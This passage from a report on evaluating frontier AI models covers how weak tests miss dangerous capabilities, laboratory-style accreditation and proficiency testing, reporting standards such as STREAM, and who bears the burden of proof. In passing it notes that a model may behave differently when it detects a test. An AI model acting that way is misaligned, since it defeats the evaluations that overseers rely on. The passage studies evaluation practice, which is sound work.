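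A second test of the weaker kind catches half of those 50 if its errors are independent of the first test's. That leaves 25 dangerous models among 925, or 2.7%. A third independent weak test would lower the probability to 1.4%, almost as low as one strong test would. But if both tests have the same flaw, such as a scaffold that breaks on long tasks, the second catches none of the 50 and the probability stays at 5.3%, as it would even with a hundred weak tests that had that flaw. Real pairs of tests often fall between independence and complete overlap.

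The starting probability matters too. If a newer model has a 50% chance of having the capability before testing, a negative result from the stronger test still leaves a 9% chance. Two governments can therefore accept the same test result but reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

Positive results are easier for another party to rely on, because elicitation matters much less once the model has succeeded. If a log shows a model breaking into a test network, a sceptic can check each step without trusting the evaluator's choice of prompt or budget. Cheating can produce a false positive, but the log often helps to expose that too.

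An institute that reruns another's test can catch accidents, such as a crashed sandbox, but any flaw in the tasks or the grader will affect both results (a common-mode failure). Once one institute has run a test properly, a second will usually learn more from a different test, even one that is no better. Sharing software and log formats still makes sense because it saves money that institutes can spend on building separate tests.

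### How accredited laboratories share results

Evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a capability, and they can't do these calculations properly without that information. Laboratories that test water or blood have a similar problem, and their fields use accreditation to deal with it. Accreditation bodies check testing and calibration laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for competence. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, according to ILAC's *Accredited Conformity Assessment Bodies*.

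Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement. Each then treats laboratories accredited by the others as if it had accredited them itself (International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), 2016). By 2016, more than 90 bodies had signed. A manufacturer can have a product tested at home and sell it abroad without repeating the test, an aim that ILAC sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The Global Accreditation Cooperation, a new organisation, took over the arrangements on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

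Laboratories also take proficiency tests. A provider sends many laboratories the same sample and compares their answers with an assigned value, *X*. A common score is

*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*,

where *x* is the laboratory's answer and *σ* is the spread the provider considers acceptable. A score beyond ±2 is usually a warning, and one beyond ±3 a failure. Suppose several AI evaluators measure the same model's success rate on the same tasks, with *X* = 40% and *σ* = 5 percentage points. An evaluator who reports 28% has a *z* of −2.4 and should look for a fault in its set-up.

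Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators, and suggest hiding some test cases among routine ones so that evaluators don't know when they are being checked. For example, a provider could train some models to have a known dangerous-looking skill and mix them with models that lack it. The share that an evaluator catches would estimate *s*. The provider would need dozens of models, because if an evaluator caught nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Skills added on purpose might also be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

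### What AI testing lacks

According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are no criteria or institutions yet for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, provides for the state to recognise qualified evaluators, but doesn't require developers to use them. The ISO/IEC 42006 standard applies to organisations that audit how companies manage AI. A company could pass such an audit and still use a test that misses a dangerous capability.

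A competent laboratory also needs a method that can support the claim. Kalkar and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. AI evaluators have much less to compare their tests with. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks provided some evidence for comparison, but such trials are slow and cover only part of what an attacker would have to do.

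Laboratories can check their instruments with reference materials, which are samples with certified properties, but no AI model has a certified level of hacking ability. A model's behaviour is also less stable than the properties of a steel bar, because the provider can update the model and it may behave differently if it detects a test.

Accreditation would also have to keep up with methods that go out of date within months. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what an overseer can check now, such as expertise, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. The overseer would approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so approval to assess AI tutors wouldn't cover hacking tests. This seems reasonable. Governments could first accept each other's logs and positive results, and wait for better evidence on detection rates before automatically accepting negative results.

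### What evaluators should report

Without accreditation, readers have to judge each result from the evaluator's report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard asks developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. It also asks them to report uncertainty, compare the model with human experts where possible, and state what result would have changed their conclusion.

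Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before it. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation and stating what would disprove the conclusion. Without such details, a reader can hardly estimate how often a test would miss a capability.

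The companies also left out different things, so each could improve its reports by copying the others. For the virology test, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti were applying a standard they had all helped to write, STREAM, but they explained their ratings and invited the companies to dispute them.

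STREAM assesses the report rather than the test, so a full description of a bad test would earn full marks, though it would make the fault easier to find. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a related standard, VERSIO-AI, for studies of AI in applied fields, which covers the model version and the method of elicitation. Without these details, readers may mistake a result from an old model with a simple prompt for evidence of what AI can do now.

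ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post from Canada's AI safety institute, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. But they should withhold dangerous data, attack techniques and some of the test questions. The public would get the fewest of these sensitive details, trusted governments could get more, and developers would get what they need to fix weaknesses.

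The Canadian institute notes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce contamination much, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. For dangerous datasets, it suggests withholding the questions and describing how they were made and checked. The errors in FrontierMath showed that such a description isn't enough to establish that hidden questions are sound.

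A better safeguard is to let a second trusted party inspect the hidden questions. STREAM similarly recommends that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in their report.

### The burden of proof

Some critics object to the whole system, however well evaluators report their results. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that developers should have to prove that their work won't cause human extinction. Under the present system, evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. The essay also argues that evaluators make companies look responsible while depending on them for access, and that testing draws effort away from passing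 laws.

Readers of the essay replied that the public already had the burden of proof, because companies can generally sell a new product until lawmakers restrict it. One compared AI with medicines in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. Another argued that lawmakers can more easily require tests if competent evaluators already exist. Illinois has since passed such a requirement. According to Kalkar and colleagues, under its July 2026 law large frontier developers must undergo annual outside audits from 2028.

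The rule for using a test result determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose a weak test finds no dangerous capability in a model, but there is still a 5% chance that the model has one. If the rule allows release unless evaluators find the capability, the developer can sell the model. If the rule requires the probability to be below 1%, the developer has to withhold the model or pay for better tests. Safety cases are meant to put the burden on the developer, as the second rule does. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests.

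The essay's objection is still persuasive where no such rule exists, because a company can advertise a negative result however weak the test was. Evaluators can make this harder by publishing what their test might have missed. The essay also claims that no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model. Test results can stop a release, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but those were the company's own tests.

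In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks evaluations are essential to policy but worries about alarming results that have no consequences. If evaluators raise concerns about one model after another and each goes on sale without obvious harm, people will take later warnings less seriously. Publicity makes this worse, because frightening demonstrations attract attention and can make a developer's product look impressive.

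Leicht suggests that evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. The recommendation should make clear whether the concern is the current model or where the technology is heading. Someone other than the evaluator could write it, which would keep the measurement separate from the judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether standard tests narrow the search

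Shared tests may lead everyone to look for the same dangers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can score, even if that is a poor substitute for what they want to know. Kalkar and colleagues object that plans for outside evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harms from the products built on them. They add that many evaluators share social circles and views about risk with the developers' staff.

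Including more countries in a joint test only partly solves this. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing tasks or languages from setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm. An institute can translate hundreds of tasks into Kiswahili and still be unable to add to the framework a danger that matters more in Kenya than in Britain.

But without standard tests, each developer can choose which dangers to look for and pick tests it expects to pass. A common list of tests at least lets outsiders see what the list omits. Evaluators can also standardise reports and grading while leaving the choice of tests open. The Canadian institute favours flexible report templates because rigid rules could encourage gaming and limit innovation.

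A simple calculation shows when evaluators should look beyond the standard tests. Suppose there are ten dangerous capabilities, and a model has an independent 5% chance of having each. Standard tests cover six of them and detect each 90% of the time. If all six tests find nothing, there is still a 21% chance that the model has at least one of the ten, mostly because of the four that nobody tested. Improving the six tests to detect each capability 99% of the time lowers this only to 19%. Instead adding rough tests for the other four, which detect each capability only half the time, lowers it to 13% if they also find nothing.

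An evaluator who has run good standard tests should therefore spend some of the remaining budget on testing for neglected dangers, even if the first tests are crude. The calculation assumes that someone can list all ten capabilities. To find unlisted dangers, evaluators have to read transcripts without a fixed checklist, study incidents and give researchers with different backgrounds time to explore the model.
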